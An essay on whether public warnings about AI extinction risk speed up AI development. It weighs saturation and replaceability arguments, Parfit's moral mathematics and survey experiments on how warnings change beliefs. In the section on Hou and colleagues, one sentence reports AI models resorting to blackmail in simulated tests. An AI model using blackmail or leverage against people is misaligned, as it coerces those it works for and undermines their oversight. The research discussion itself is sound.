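He also thought that a strong enough argument that a danger is real could prevent it. If someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. In his view, the arguments for and against AI being dangerous are much weaker, so people choose sides by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". Together with Karnofsky's story, this suggests that a half-convincing warning could be worse than either no warning or a fully convincing one, because it may persuade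 people that AI will be powerful without persuading anyone to stop building it.

### Whether warnings and AI progress feed each other

In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit published advice based on a year of talking about AI risk in the Czech media. He wrote that ideas about AI doom, meaning the expectation that AI will probably destroy humanity, had "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship" with ideas about a race to AGI.

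A reader asked him to explain. Another suggested that both sets of ideas rest on the same premises, that AGI will arrive soon and have godlike power. People who accept these premises may want to build AGI first or to shut the effort down, depending on how hard they think alignment is. Publicity for either side spreads the premises they share, which frustrated the second reader, who rejected them.

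Kulveit replied that the influence ran both ways. The race made doom easier to imagine, and he thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably done more to spread fear of AI than all earlier AI safety outreach. In the other direction, people who believe that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does may feel that careful people like themselves should be at the front of the race. Kulveit added that he was looking only at how ideas spread and did not claim that this was the most useful way to see the matter.

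One reader doubted that warnings speed up AI development on net. The reader argued that warnings might draw more people into building AI at first, but would draw many more into safety research or attempts to slow development. That could lead to legislation and delay AGI. Neither this reader nor Kulveit offered any numbers, so the exchange did not settle the disagreement.

Kulveit's remark inspired *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. Toxoplasma is a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and the rodents they eat. The post proposes that belief in AI doom and progress in what AI systems can do sustain each other in a similar way.

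Engineers who hear warnings that AI could cause catastrophe may find the technical problem irresistible, or decide that a race is under way and join it. Funders and executives may see a huge opportunity. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur who reasons that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone must also be powerful enough to make its owners billionaires.

Each advance in AI, in turn, makes warnings seem more relevant. Yudkowsky had written about doom for many years, but he got an article in *TIME* and a TED talk only after AI had improved dramatically. People who fear AI also bring more attention to each new system by following and discussing it closely. And the two camps give each other an opponent, which helps both spread their ideas.

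The evidence is much stronger for one of these directions than for the other. ChatGPT almost certainly made people more receptive to warnings. The post supports the claim that warnings speed up progress mostly by describing what engineers and funders might decide. It also cites a remark by Altman, who credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

The strength of the feedback loop between AI progress and warnings depends on both links. Suppose one unit of AI progress produces *w* units of warnings, and one unit of warnings produces *a* units of further progress. Each unit of progress then leads to *aw* more, which leads to (*aw*)² more, and so on. If *aw* is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − *aw*) units. If *w* is 2 and *a* is 0.02, the loop adds about 4 per cent to the original progress. If *a* is 0.25 instead, the loop doubles the original progress. These numbers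 are invented, but they show that a loop can exist and have little effect. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of *a*.

The post's author was not fully confident that the evidence was enough to show the idea was true or useful, and thought it applied more to claims that doom is very likely than to general support for safety research. The author also pointed out that the loop could exist whether or not the warnings were right.

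### Whether silence would be safer

Some readers of the toxoplasma post asked what someone who believed it should do. One argued that if people respond to a warning of doom by building the technology faster, silence will not save them either. They will still build it, perhaps a little more slowly, and it will certainly kill them because nobody will have discussed the danger. The only alternative this commenter saw was to deter investors by dismissing AI as empty hype. That would mean repeating what critics such as Bender say without believing it, and the commenter thought nobody would be fooled.

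The commenter was right that silence would not make AI safe, but wrong to treat disaster as certain without public warnings. The people building AI might discover some of the dangers themselves, and even a small delay could give them time to do so. There is also a middle course between silence and a public campaign. Karnofsky was tempted to speak only to people he knew well or expected to take in the important details, though he decided communicators could do better.

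Another commenter drew a comparison with the history of the atomic bomb, arguing that nobody should blame Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima, or even blame the later letter to President Franklin Roosevelt without considering what would have happened otherwise. Einstein signed that letter in 1939 to warn Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build such a bomb. The letter is an awkward example for anyone who defends warnings, because the United States eventually built one first. But the commenter's point about alternatives still holds. Without the letter, the American government might have started later, or physicists might have published results that helped other countries.

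The same comparison applies to warnings about AI, and the answer may have changed since the earliest ones. Another commenter's first thought was that the hype and incentives already driving AI had become much stronger than anything safety advocates could add.

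## The view that existing hype makes the added harm small

Someone can accept that warnings sped up AI development in the past and still doubt that one more would do much harm now. In 2023, a reader of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* thought that hype and incentives had outgrown anything safety advocates could add. The reader wrote that the cat was "already out of the bag" and that the most advocates could do was keep building awareness of the danger, but admitted that something about this reasoning seemed "uncritical".

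Others in the discussion reached similar conclusions for different reasons. One thought that warnings had mattered in the past, because OpenAI existed partly because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but was unsure how much they still mattered now that the profits were so obvious. Another doubted that warnings had mattered much even then, since AI might have advanced as fast without OpenAI. This person expected people to pursue AGI from now on for profit, power and status.

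Will Petillo set out a fuller version of this view in mid-2025, in a reply to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, Marcus (2025) had argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could not reliably follow the rules of chess even though they could explain them perfectly well, and so should not run armies or infrastructure. He added that hyping them was harmful because it led people to deploy them more widely. Petillo took "hype" to include warnings that AI will escape human control, and he doubted that those warnings had this effect. In his view, the hype that matters is the kind that influences large investors and military officers, who he assumed listen to corporate sales pitches more than to academics on the internet or protesters with signs. He thought they were driven by fear of missing out on the next big thing rather than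 by thoughts of *The Terminator*, in an industry where losing market share is a bigger threat than losing the money invested.

Petillo also asked Marcus to look closely at why people develop AI instead of lumping all their motives together as "hype". That good advice also applies to Petillo's own claim, which he offered as an assumption. He was answering a worry about over-reliance, and an investor who ignores protesters when buying software might still listen to someone else when deciding what to build. His claim also fits protesters better than it fits the people who first spread the idea. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field in which researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach talked privately for years and saw little reason to explain AGI to anyone else. If that is right, many early warnings went directly to the kind of people Petillo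 considers most important.

### Saturation, small share and replaceability

The claim that existing hype makes new warnings nearly harmless covers at least three arguments, and evidence for one may not support the others.

An audience is saturated if its members already believe that AI is powerful. A warning can't teach them this, so it can't lead them to start building AI for that reason. Polls can measure how much of the general public already believes it.

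According to the small-share argument, companies, investors and journalists produce most of the excitement about AI, and advocates produce only a little. But the advocates' share can change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to spread warnings. It said a wave of viral videos could cause trouble for the super PACs (American campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that Silicon Valley was backing to limit restrictions on the industry.

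Replaceability is the claim that someone else would have told the same people much the same thing, so that silence would have prevented nothing.

A briefing for a minister who has never thought about AI is a tiny share of the world's talk about it, so the small-share argument fully applies. But the minister still has everything to learn about AI, and perhaps nobody else would have given the briefing. An audience that has never heard of AI is not saturated either, but a warning to it would be replaceable if an advertising campaign were about to reach the same people.

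Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, used all these ideas to defend safety research. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post that disagrees with him, quotes the passage. Christiano expected the AI progress that safety researchers cause by accident to be a small part of the total, because they are few, they are not trying to speed anything up, and extra effort in the field brings diminishing returns. He was also increasingly certain that others would have developed the method anyway. Research improves AI systems directly, whereas a public warning affects them only through what other people decide to do. Advocates can still defend a warning in the same way, but the defence depends on how many people the warning moves and what they would have done without it.

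### How much one more warning adds

Let *H* now stand for the level of hype and *L*(*H*) for the harm it does, measured perhaps in days by which dangerous AI arrives earlier. A warning that adds an amount *d* to the hype does this much harm:

*L*(*H* + *d*) − *L*(*H*)

When *d* is small, the added harm is roughly *d* multiplied by the slope of the curve *L* at *H*. So a large *H* makes the added harm small only if it also makes *d* small or the slope shallow.

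If the curve is a straight line, the simplest case, each added unit of hype brings dangerous AI closer by the same amount (say, one hour), whether a thousand units came before it or a million. The advocate's share of the total is about a thousand times smaller in the second case, but the harm is the same. The commenter who wrote that commercial hype "far outweighed" the contribution of advocates was comparing *d* with *H*, and that comparison alone doesn't determine the slope.

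Now suppose that the curve flattens, so that harm grows with the square root of hype. When *H* is 100, one more unit of hype adds about 0.05 to the harm, and when *H* is 10,000, it adds about 0.005. Existing hype does make the next warning less harmful in this case, but a hundredfold rise in hype reduces the added harm only tenfold.

There are two reasons to expect the added harm to shrink somewhat as hype grows. First, a country has only so many engineers who could switch to AI, and those most easily tempted will go first. Second, according to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, attempts to change people's beliefs work best on non-specialists, especially the first time, and work badly on people who know the subject well. A failed attempt makes the next one harder because the listener comes away knowing more.

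Some harms, though, happen only when hype crosses a threshold. Suppose a cabinet of twenty ministers will start a crash programme to build powerful AI as soon as eleven of them favour it. Persuading any of the first ten has no effect, persuading the eleventh starts the programme, and persuading the other nine changes nothing. The next warning therefore becomes more dangerous as hype approaches the threshold, and becomes harmless only after hype has crossed it. The race between the large American companies may already be past that point, but a government that has not yet decided to join the race may still be one minister short.

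Speakers seldom know where a threshold lies. If it is equally likely to lie at any of a thousand messages, each message has a one in a thousand chance of setting off the whole harm. The expected harm of each message, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its chance, is then a thousandth of the total, the same as if harm rose in proportion to the number of messages. A speaker who is this uncertain therefore can't count the expected harm of a message as smaller just because most messages will turn out to have done nothing.

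The saturation argument is that the harm curve *L* has become nearly flat at the existing level of hype *H*, or that *d*, the hype a speaker adds, is close to zero because the audience has little left to learn. The replaceability argument compares speaking with what would have happened otherwise. If other people would have added an amount *r* in the speaker's place, the harm of speaking is *L*(*H* + *d*) − *L*(*H* + *r*), which is zero when *r* equals *d*, however steep the curve. The small-share argument is only that *d* is small compared with *H*, which doesn't show that the added harm is small unless saturation or replaceability also holds.

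### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advocate posts a video that 500,000 people watch. It persuades 5 per cent of the viewers who did not already believe that AI will be powerful, and one in a thousand of those persuaded joins the race to build it.

| | 10% of viewers already convinced | 80% of viewers already convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers not yet convinced | 450,000 | 100,000 |
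| Viewers the video persuades | 22,500 | 5,000 |
| Persuaded viewers who join the race | 22.5 | 5 |

Saturation has cut the harm by more than three quarters. It could easily cut it further, because when 80 per cent of the audience already believes, the rest are probably harder to persuade. If the video persuades only 2 per cent of them, two people join the race.

But this calculation counts no recruits among viewers who were already convinced, even though someone may believe for years that AI is powerful without acting on it. Bostrom's attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to an idea that is already public, applies to these people. If the video prompts one in 50,000 of the convinced viewers to act, it adds one recruit to the race in the first audience and eight in the second, bringing the totals to 23.5 and 13. Widespread belief therefore protects less than it appears to in the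 table, unless people who believe have also already decided what to do.

Recruits also differ enormously in how much harm they add. If an engineer who joins the race adds one unit of harm, a wealthy founder who hires a thousand engineers adds 1,000. If each newly persuaded viewer has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming such a founder, the video produces an average of 0.05 founders from the second audience. That adds an average of 50 units of harm, ten times as much as the five ordinary recruits. A minister who starts a national programme could add even more.

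Yet about 95 in every 100 such videos would recruit no founder. An advocate could spend years giving talks, see a handful of students join AI companies, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the damage was slight. One participant in the *Toxoplasma* discussion looked for evidence that warnings had sped up AI, thought of the founding of OpenAI and a few rivals, and asked whether there was anything else on that scale. If there is not, most of the harm from warnings may have come from a few conversations or books that reached future founders.

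This part of the harm depends on whether the few people with enough money or authority believed in powerful AI before they heard the warning. It makes little difference whether 10 or 80 per cent of the public already believes in it. Most technology investors surely believed in it soon after ChatGPT appeared, but a general or a finance minister with other things to worry about might not have.

### Parfit on small contributions

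In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) examined the idea that a contribution is harmless because it is small. He observed that people used to live in small communities and could affect only a few others, whereas each person can now have "real though small effects on thousands or millions of people". He thought that ordinary moral thinking had not adjusted to this change.

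In one of Parfit's examples, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that worsens the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any victim to notice. By the end, all the victims are in agony. If effects too small to notice did not count, none of the torturers would have done anything wrong, which Parfit thought absurd. Each press adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand people, so it adds as much suffering in total as inflicting the full agony on one person.

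Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) suggests correcting for this blindness by imagining that the whole of a scattered effect falls on one person. If a newspaper column makes powerful AI arrive one minute earlier, and that AI kills everyone, the minute lost by each of eight billion people adds up to about 15,000 years, or some 190 lifetimes of 80 years. If the chance that the AI kills everyone is only one in ten, the expected loss is still 19 lifetimes. This doesn't show that any real column has such an effect, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases would count the earlier arrival as a gain. But a columnist can't dismiss the effect just because it is only a minute.

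Another of the five mistakes is to hold each member of a group responsible for an equal share of what the group brings about. Advocates make it when they say they produce 1 per cent of the hype and so at most 1 per cent of the harm. Their critics make it too if they divide the harm done by all warnings among everyone who has ever given one. In the 1988 draft, Parfit wrote that such shares are acceptable only when the average effect equals the marginal effect. When the two differ, the marginal effect is what matters.

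Parfit's reasoning leaves room for the saturation argument, which one of his examples illustrates. Many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and many helpers can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to them. Each pint gives each man only one more drop. If the cart has room, each helper should still pour, because each drop is a real benefit and many men receive one. If the cart is already full, adding a pint makes a pint spill out, and nobody drinks any more. The small-share argument is that a contribution does no harm because it is so small, which Parfit rejected. The saturation argument is that the cart is already full, and Parfit accepted that this would settle the matter if it were true.

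Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore acts with imperceptible effects on large numbers of others, but found all three of his main arguments for that conclusion highly questionable, including his claim that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Her objection to that claim has little bearing on AI. Parfit himself pointed out that such doubts do not arise for effects that are merely trivial, such as a few seconds' delay to each of many commuters. Time lost before a catastrophe is also such an effect, since people can lose it whether or not they notice.

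Hiller raises a more practical challenge in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, arguing that it is appropriate to ignore many small risks. Someone who goes for a walk might trip, and staying at home slightly raises the chance of heart disease, but most people rightly think about neither. Someone who mentions AI risk over dinner could argue that the risk of adding to hype is also too small to consider. That argument is harder to make for an organisation that pays two hundred creators to make videos. Each video may carry a risk too small to think about, but the organisation is choosing all two hundred and ought to estimate their combined effect.

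### Whether others would say it anyway

Replaceability raises a different problem, because it can imply that no one in a group did harm even when the group did. Parfit imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, either of whom would have killed him alone. Given what the other did, neither made him worse off. In 1984 he concluded that people must sometimes consider what they do together as well as what each does. The second of the five mistakes he listed is to suppose, as Petersson puts it in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, that "the only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act".

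In his 1988 draft, Parfit decided that he had been mistaken four years earlier. He now held that the two men acted wrongly together, but that neither did so individually, judged only by what each shot changed. They deserve blame because each meant to kill and had reason to think that he would. On this later view, an advocate does no harm by delivering a message that somebody else was certain to deliver. That excuse doesn't cover an advocate who merely hoped somebody else would deliver it, because Parfit thought people should decide by what they have reason to believe at the time, weighting each possible effect by its probability.

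*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns researchers against assuming that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Before ChatGPT, few people worked at the leading edge of machine learning, and the market put little pressure on them. The post gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew of the technique for a few years before it became widely known. A company that wants to sell AI has every reason to say that AI is powerful, so that general claim will spread without anyone else's help. But a particular argument about why AI will be powerful soon, or about which method will make it powerful, could stay within a small circle for a long time.

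The post also holds that a small push early on can bring catastrophe much closer, because progress compounds. A critic in the comments asked for equations and supplied one in which AI's abilities grow in proportion to their present level. Under that equation, a push brings every later milestone closer only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. If abilities double every year and someone raises them by 1 per cent, everything afterwards arrives about five days early, whether the push comes this year or five years from now. One of the post's defenders replied that an extra $2 billion of investment, growing at 20 per cent a year, becomes far more after a decade. It becomes about $12.4 billion, but if all other investment grows equally fast, it is still the same fraction of the total.

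The critic was right about that model, but the result depends on the growth rate staying the same. If a warning leads someone to found a rival company, and the competition shortens AI's doubling time from twelve months to eleven, the tenth doubling will come ten months sooner. In that case the harm does build up over time. A founder can therefore do harm by speeding up growth as well as by employing more engineers.

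The post's last objection is that small accelerations would quickly add up if every safety researcher excused them. This is a sound reply to the small-share argument, since effects can add up only if each of them is real. But it does not answer someone who is truly replaceable. If each of ten advocates would have given the same speech if the others had not, none of them changes the outcome by speaking, however harmful the speech is. An agreement among all ten not to speak, or a decision by an organisation that employs them, could change the outcome, but even that would fail if a company's chief executive was ready to give the speech instead.

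### Why low harm is not yet a reason to speak

Whatever reduces the harm of a warning may also reduce its benefit. Suppose one in 200 of the people persuaded by the invented video takes up work to make AI safer. That is about 112 people if 10 per cent of the audience was already convinced, and 25 if 80 per cent was. In both cases, five people go into safety work for every one who joins the race. Saturation reduces both the harm and the benefit but leaves their ratio unchanged, so someone who thought the harm outweighed the benefit in the first case has the same reason to think so in the second.

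The small-share argument has the same weakness. Advocates cannot easily claim that their warnings have too little influence to speed up the AI race but enough to slow it down, unless the two effects work in different ways. They might, since billions of dollars are already going into AI and a little more excitement may hardly matter, while a handful of letters could sway a legislator whose vote decides a bill. But then the case for speaking out depends on influencing legislators, and advocates need some evidence that they can do so, because a campaign that does almost no harm and almost no good still uses up money and effort.

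The balance shifts in favour of warnings only if they lose their power to excite people faster than their power to make them cautious. This could happen in an audience that has heard a great deal about how capable AI will be but very little about why its makers might lose control of it. Such an audience would learn nothing new from the first half of Karnofsky's argument but a lot from the second. If the video gave one in a thousand of its already convinced viewers a new reason for caution, it would reach 50 such people in the first audience and 400 in the second, so saturation would increase the benefit. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* gives some ground for hope here. It distinguishes persuasion from framing, which changes how much weight people give to beliefs they already hold and is supposed to work better the more they know. But framing would work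 just as well for someone who wanted to present AI as a race with China.

AI company executives may also be able to replace only half of an advocate's warning. If advocates fell silent, the heads of the AI companies would go on telling people that AI will be powerful, and sometimes that it is dangerous. The post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* says in its full title that this is poisoning the well. In the discussion of the post, one participant guessed that the public finds it natural to move from "it might kill everyone" to shutting it down, and distrusts anyone who moves from the same premise to building more data centres. Listeners may suspect such a person of talking about extinction to create hype. The participant offered only an intuition about crowds as evidence. If the intuition is right, executives can replace an advocate's claim that AI is powerful,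 but not easily the claim that people should stop building it.

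## What experiments show people believe after a warning

Karnofsky's friend hears that AI could become enormously powerful and that rushing to build it could be dangerous, but takes in only the first claim. Researchers can test how often this happens by giving people a warning and then asking what they believe about the danger, the harms AI already causes, and what AI can do. So far they have often asked about the danger but rarely about what AI can do.

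An answer about AI's danger can combine a belief about how powerful AI will become with a belief about how dangerous it would then be. Suppose a woman thinks AI could cause human extinction only if it first becomes very powerful. If *p* is the chance she gives to its becoming that powerful, and *q* is the chance of extinction if it does, her overall estimate of the risk is *pq*. With *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 62.5 per cent, her estimate is 50 per cent. After a talk about AI risk, it rises to 60 per cent. She may have become more cautious about powerful AI, raising *q* to 75 per cent. But she may have left *q* alone and raised *p* to 96 per cent because the talk only made her more confident that AI will be powerful. She could even have become certain that AI will be powerful but slightly less worried about what happens then, with *p* at 100 per cent and *q* at 60 per cent. If a survey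 measured only her overall estimate, the talk would appear equally successful in all three cases.

### Estimates of the danger

The simplest studies ask people the same questions before and after they read or watch something. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, ran its first study in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch participants, who each saw one news article or video about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 for each item, and the average estimate rose after every one. A *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky called for shutting down AI development had the largest effect, about 11 percentage points, while another *TIME* article and one from Fox News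 raised the estimate by only about 4. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points, and rose least after the two items from Fox News, the outlet participants trusted least.

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and counted them as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. About half did so after the most effective items. But people who have just read that AI could kill everyone will probably mention it when asked what might cause extinction. These studies had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects. Its participants were also less familiar with the subject than people are now. In its surveys, the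 share of Americans who named AI without prompting rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 34 per cent in 2026.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles said that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control. One discussed only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The risks-only article raised people's perception of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

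Readers of all three articles were also more willing than the control group to have a federal agency regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful article most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Noah Wilson saw a similar pattern in a pilot study of a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. After reading it, 52 per cent of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

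Johanna's articles told readers both that AI could become very powerful and that this could end badly, and on average readers became more supportive of restricting it. This is some evidence against the fear that listeners usually miss the second point. But a minority may still have reacted like Karnofsky's friend, and someone can want a regulator at home while also wanting to beat China. Johanna asked people to treat the results with caution because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader of her post added that, with only one article for each tone, something other than tone might explain why the articles had different effects. That criticism does not affect the comparison with the control group.

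Readers of the hopeful and fearful articles were also slightly more likely to say they would look for more information and start conversations about the risks, but nobody followed up to find out what they told their friends.

### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much longer warning. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event.

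Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, a rise of 20 points between midpoints. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median exaggerates the change because it moved up a whole range even though 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the rest, 29 chose a higher range the second time and six chose a lower one.

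The average estimate rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. The average rose by 10 points among the 31 who were moderately familiar with the arguments and by 3 points among the 32 who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the least familiar group did not rise more because it had more room to rise. But Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had already known, and an hour of discussion might have changed their answers. The two experts' lower estimates could also easily be due to chance.

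People also became more confident in their estimates, again especially the newcomers. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

These results are weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its initial median was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that, without a control group, they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to seem worried after hearing them. They didn't contact people again, so the change may have faded within a week. They also had an interest in the result, because Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, and Kestin moderated.

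The survey had no question about how powerful people expected AI to become. A warning like Soares's talk ought to raise *q*, because his book is largely about why the makers of superintelligence would fail to control it. But the newcomers who raised their estimates may have been hearing for the first time that anyone expects superintelligence.

### Worry about present harms

The evidence about the distraction argument is much stronger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

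Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to see either no headlines or five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group saw headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another saw headlines about its immediate harms, and a third saw headlines about its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect people's answers.

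Afterwards they asked people about existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. In February they asked about capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They later suspected that people's answers mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). In June they asked all three questions.

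The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so the researchers also adjusted the *p*-values for the number of tests. An adjusted value below 0.05 conventionally means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
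|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
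| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one result suggests that such warnings distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in June. Half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the effect might be real in Britain, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

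The June experiment was also large enough for its null results to be informative. Based on the unadjusted *p*-values, we can estimate that the data would be hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about a fifth of a point, on the ten-point scale, in people's ratings of either the likelihood or the impact of immediate harms. People still thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, also found that existential risk was the weakest of its themes for mobilising the public.

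A few headlines about extinction do not make people stop worrying about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. People rated each harm separately, so they could say they were very worried about all of them, whereas newspapers and legislatures have to choose among them. Critics also complain that stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms. The best test of that complaint would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, because a comparison with people who read nothing can't show the effect of replacing one story with another. Hoes and Gilardi's design allows that test, but their article focuses on the effect of the existential headlines alone.

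### Beliefs about what AI can do

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of what the researchers call AI's capability. This isn't a clear measure of hype, because the question was about particular harms and asked about AI's capability to cause them and their likelihood together. Someone who rates AI as more capable of destroying humanity may believe that it will be more intelligent, or that its makers will be more careless.

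The February rise in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms is more suggestive. It counts against the distraction argument, but it could also be a small sign of hype. People who read that AI might end civilisation may have come to think it more powerful in general, and so more able to do everything else. Or the headlines may just have put them in a gloomy mood, so that they expected worse of AI in every respect. Their ratings of AI's benefits could help separate these explanations. If the headlines made AI seem more powerful, people should also have rated it as more capable of doing good, whereas gloom should have lowered that rating or left it unchanged.

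Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about benefits, and in May they also asked them how powerful they thought AI was. The main text of their article does not report how the existential headlines affected either answer. They deposited their data in a public archive, so someone could check for these effects without recruiting new participants.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to measuring beliefs about what AI can do. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They gave 718 Americans without a background in computer science neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the system as thinking or deciding, while others described it as a tool that people use. The wording made little or no difference to almost every belief they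 measured. Critics who blame human-sounding language for inflating people's views of AI may therefore overestimate the effect of a single reading, though years of exposure could still have an effect.

To check that their method could detect any change, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a packet of alarming texts. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's report that AI models had resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. According to one passage, AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Before and after reading, participants answered six questions about AI replacing people. These included whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, whether they would want it to take over those jobs, and whether it would put human experts out of work.

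The answers to the six questions, taken together, hardly changed. Using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, Hou and colleagues found that the combined result was about seven times as likely if the packet had no effect as if it had one. But there was overwhelming evidence that readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively. They also seemed to lose confidence that testing could make AI safe, though the questions about testing differed before and after, which may explain part of that change.

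The result is encouraging for people who give warnings, since readers became more negative about AI without seeming to expect more of it. But the combined score mixes beliefs about ability with preferences. If the packet made people think AI doctors would be better but also made them less willing to be treated by one, the two changes could cancel out. Answers to the individual questions could have shown whether this happened, but the results were inconclusive, which is not surprising with 97 people. Someone could also expect AI to become dangerously powerful at hacking without expecting it to teach children well.

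One result hinted in the other direction. After reading the packet, people used more human terms to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of about 2.7, slightly smaller than one they call weak elsewhere in the paper.

### Warnings about error and warnings about power

Some warnings lower people's opinion of AI's abilities. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied people who use chatbots for health information. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the common chatbot disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four first went through a series of cards describing particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some cards were about AI risks in general and others about health, and some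 groups also learned how language models work and why this leads to errors. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

People who had seen the cards trusted chatbots less than the disclaimer group did, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13. This is a moderate difference, a little under half a standard deviation. Trust was lower on every part of the scale, including the part about whether chatbots are competent, honest and well-meaning and the part about willingness to follow their advice. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. The cards also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but not for companionship.

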